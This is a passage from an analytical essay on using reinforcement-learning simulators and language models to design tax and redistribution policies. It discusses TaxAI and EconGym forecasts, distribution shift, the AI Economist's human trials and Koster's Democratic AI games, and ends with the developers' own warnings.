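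The simulator forecast the overall economy well in calm conditions. Starting from the observed economy of 2023, it forecast output, consumption and capital for 2024 to within 0.8% of the actual figures. Output usually grows by 2–3% in such a year, so repeating the previous year's figure would also have come fairly close. In longer forecasts for 2020–2024, the simulator predicted the level of output better than an established economic model by Mark Gertler, with a typical error of about 2.5% compared with about 3.7% for Gertler's model. The two models predicted yearly output growth equally well, but neither predicted the fall in 2020.

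Adjusting the simulator to past data reduced the overall error by 45% in the runs used for the adjustment and by 33% in new runs of the same years, but by only 17% under the new conditions of 2020–2025. Distribution shift can therefore affect simulators as well as policies.

To study responses to policy, Mi and colleagues simulated government debt rising to 180% of output by 2018, compared with 105% in the reference case, and returning to the reference level in 2024. Consumption rose and total investment fell in both their simulator and Gertler's model. But output rose by 0.1% in the simulator and fell by 0.5% in Gertler's model, where the capital stock also shrank. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which model is right, because nobody observed what would have happened with more borrowing. As Lucas argued, a better forecasting record does not settle a question about policy.

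They also used the simulator to choose policies. A language model proposed taxes, tried them in the simulator and picked one based on the results. In a version of the economy with an epidemic in 2020, simulated output by 2025 was 10.29% higher than when the language model chose taxes directly. Without the epidemic, it was 8.89% higher. But the same simulator guided the choice and measured the gain, so a policy that benefited from one of its errors would still score well.

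The gain also depends on a part of the simulator that fits the data poorly. In the epidemic version, lower taxes increased hours worked by 15.28%, which raised output, but the network explained little of the variation in how people changed their hours. It may also have reversed cause and effect. In survey data, people who start working more earn more, so the network could have learned to predict longer hours from higher income. A tax cut that raises after-tax income would then make simulated people work more, even if real people would not. Because the network stays fixed, any such error would persist when taxes change.

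Researchers could test the simulator against a real policy, such as the stimulus payments the US government sent households in 2020 and 2021. They would first use the simulator to predict how spending and hours worked responded to the payments, then compare the predictions with the survey. A close match would be better evidence for the simulator's policy advice than another accurate forecast in a calm year.

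### Will the next crisis resemble a tested one?

The pandemic also shows why a policy may fail even if the simulator is accurate for the shocks that researchers tested. After the forecasts missed the 2020 downturn, Mi and colleagues imposed a shock by limiting hours worked to 92% of what households planned. Simulated output fell by 3.3% and consumption by 4.4%. Once the limit ended, simulated output grew by 5.2% in 2021, compared with 6.1% in reality, and consumption grew by 3.1%, compared with 8.5%. The simulator could reproduce much of the pandemic's course, but only after the researchers specified the kind of shock.

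In this simulated pandemic, the real wage rose by 4.5% because labour became scarce relative to capital. But in LAMP's slowdown and crisis, TaxAI's equations imply lower wages. A household that had learned to treat falling wages as the sign of a crisis might therefore mistake a pandemic for good times.

A government could at least check whether a new crisis resembles the tested ones. It could take the figures that the policy observes, such as wages and wealth, and compare their current values and recent changes with those in the tests. If wages were rising while output fell, and no test had included that combination, the government would have a reason not to rely on the policy. This check would miss changes that the policy does not observe, such as a higher interest rate in TaxAI.

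### Learned policies tested on people

Researchers have also tried learned policies on people, who may respond differently from simulated participants. Zheng and colleagues tested taxes from the 2020 version of the AI Economist with US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four played the house-building game for five minutes at a time. They played under no taxes, US federal taxes, the Saez tax and a learned tax, in random order. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their income and labour in the game.

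To make the game playable, the researchers removed trade, charged labour costs only for building, and reduced the income brackets to a third of their original size because people earned less than the simulated agents. They ran 57 games with 58 participants and then 68 games with 57 participants. They excluded 14 of these games in which the group produced fewer than 1,000 coins, often because of connection problems or inactive players.

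The learned tax did about as well as the Saez and US federal taxes on equality multiplied by production, and significantly better than no tax. It did significantly better than all three alternatives on a second measure, which gives more weight to people with less money. The two results come from different batches of games.

In simulation, the learned tax scored 16% higher than Saez on equality multiplied by production. But that tax changed from year to year, while the human participants played under a fixed schedule that had only matched Saez in simulation. The experiment therefore supports the simulator's prediction for the fixed schedule but does not test the more successful changing tax. Excluding games with low production also makes the results less certain, because a tax that discourages work could itself cause low production.

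Unlike the simulated agents, some people blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners. Removing trade may have encouraged this, because people could no longer profit from selling to each other.

### Imitating people instead of assuming they are rational

Human data can improve a policy before anyone tests it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, studied a game in which four players decide how many of their coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution scheme divides it among the players. One player receives 10 coins per round, and the other three each receive an identical amount, between 2 and 10.

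The researchers first trained virtual players to imitate people, using about 4,000 records from earlier games. They then trained a scheme to win the virtual players' votes. In the main experiments, which had 4,776 participants in total, new groups played ten rounds under each of two schemes and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers separately compared the learned scheme with human referees who had practised for about an hour.

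| Alternative | Share of votes for the learned scheme |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player's own contribution plus 60% | 60.8% |
| Payment according to the share of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Scheme trained on rational virtual players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The comparison with rational virtual players is the most relevant to simulators like TaxAI, where households learn to maximise their own reward. When players started with unequal amounts, the scheme trained on rational players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, and the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When players started with equal amounts, the two schemes were about equally popular. A simulator with rational agents can therefore be adequate in one setting and misleading in another, even within the same game.

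Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used a similar method for a shared resource that can run out. A scheme distributes resources from a pool of up to 200 units among four players. The players decide how much to return, and the returned amount grows by 40%. If they keep too much, the pool empties and the game ends. In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups for up to 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four schemes.

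The learned scheme produced about 150% more for the players than the best alternative, which gave out resources in proportion to what each player had returned. It was also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with almost 0.4. The learned scheme often cut off players who returned too little, but soon gave them another chance. Under the proportional scheme, a player who returned nothing received nothing from then on.

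About 36% of groups under the learned scheme reached the last round with all four players still receiving resources, compared with 30% under a mixture of equal and proportional shares and none under the proportional scheme. The difference between 36% and 30% is about two groups out of 40, so the learned scheme's clearest advantage was in how much people earned rather than how often it kept everyone in the game.

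The virtual players had closely predicted people's behaviour under the new scheme. They were fixed imitations of past behaviour, and according to the Lucas critique, such imitations should fail when the policy changes. A likely reason for their success is that the researchers had collected human data under many different schemes, from fully equal to fully proportional, so the data already showed how people respond to different policies. National economic data rarely vary this much, because a country has only one tax system at a time.

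Koster and colleagues also studied how the learned scheme worked and wrote a simpler rule that imitates it. The rule sustained the pool equally well and was more popular with players. A government could find this approach useful because it could publish and debate a simple rule without putting a neural network in charge.

### How a game differs from an economy

The experiments provide evidence about how real people respond, but only in small, short games. Participants played for minutes and could earn a few dollars or pounds. Within the game they had no mortgages, children or careers, and they could not lose their home through a bad decision. In a real economy, people can spend years finding ways around a tax, vote against it or change jobs.

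Four players also notice each other's actions more easily than millions of taxpayers do. In the redistribution game, a rich player who stopped contributing visibly harmed the others. A single taxpayer has almost no effect on national revenue, so taxpayers' behaviour may depend less on feelings of fairness or anger towards particular people and more on habits, employers and tax advisers.

None of these experiments tested a policy in a crisis. Researchers could do so in the shared-resource game by cutting the growth of returned resources from 40% to 20% halfway through, without retraining the scheme. Players would then have to return 83% of what they receive to keep the pool steady, instead of 71%. The experiment would show whether a scheme that worked in good times keeps people cooperating when they have to return more, and whether virtual players trained on data from good times still predict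 what people do.

A regional trial would come closer to a real economy because people would face the policy in their daily lives. But it would still miss some effects of a national policy. If one town cuts taxes, people may move there from neighbouring towns, so the trial would overstate how much the same cut would increase work across the country.

### The developers' own warnings

The researchers who built these systems advise against applying the results directly. Zheng and colleagues do not endorse the learned tax schedule for the real economy, although its results with people were encouraging. In their 2021 paper, they write that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy" and call for simulations fitted to real data and for policies that people can understand. They also warn that someone could manipulate a future simulator to favour policies that increase inequality,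 then present the result as the neutral advice of an AI system. To make this harder, they recommend that any real policy based on a simulation come with code that outsiders can inspect.

In EconGym, Mi and colleagues criticise the AI Economist's world of wood and stone as too simple for its policies to transfer well to a real economy. Their later simulator has banks, pensions and survey data, but it disagrees with Gertler's model, which shows that extra detail does not guarantee the right response to a policy.

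Koster and colleagues reject the idea of an "AI government" that makes decisions without people. They see their method as a way to develop proposals that elected representatives can adopt or reject. A scheme that wins most votes can still treat a minority badly, so they suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider field, in which researchers train neural networks to design auctions and taxes.

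Reinforcement learning is already used in other fields. Rawat's chapter on real-world applications has headings for recommendations, auction bidding, pricing, inventory, physical systems and the training of language models, but none for taxation or monetary policy. One likely reason is that these businesses can learn from mistakes without doing much harm. An online shop can try a new price on 1% of its customers and withdraw it the next day. A government that tries a new income tax may wait a year or more for the first full results, and by then the tax has affected millions of people.
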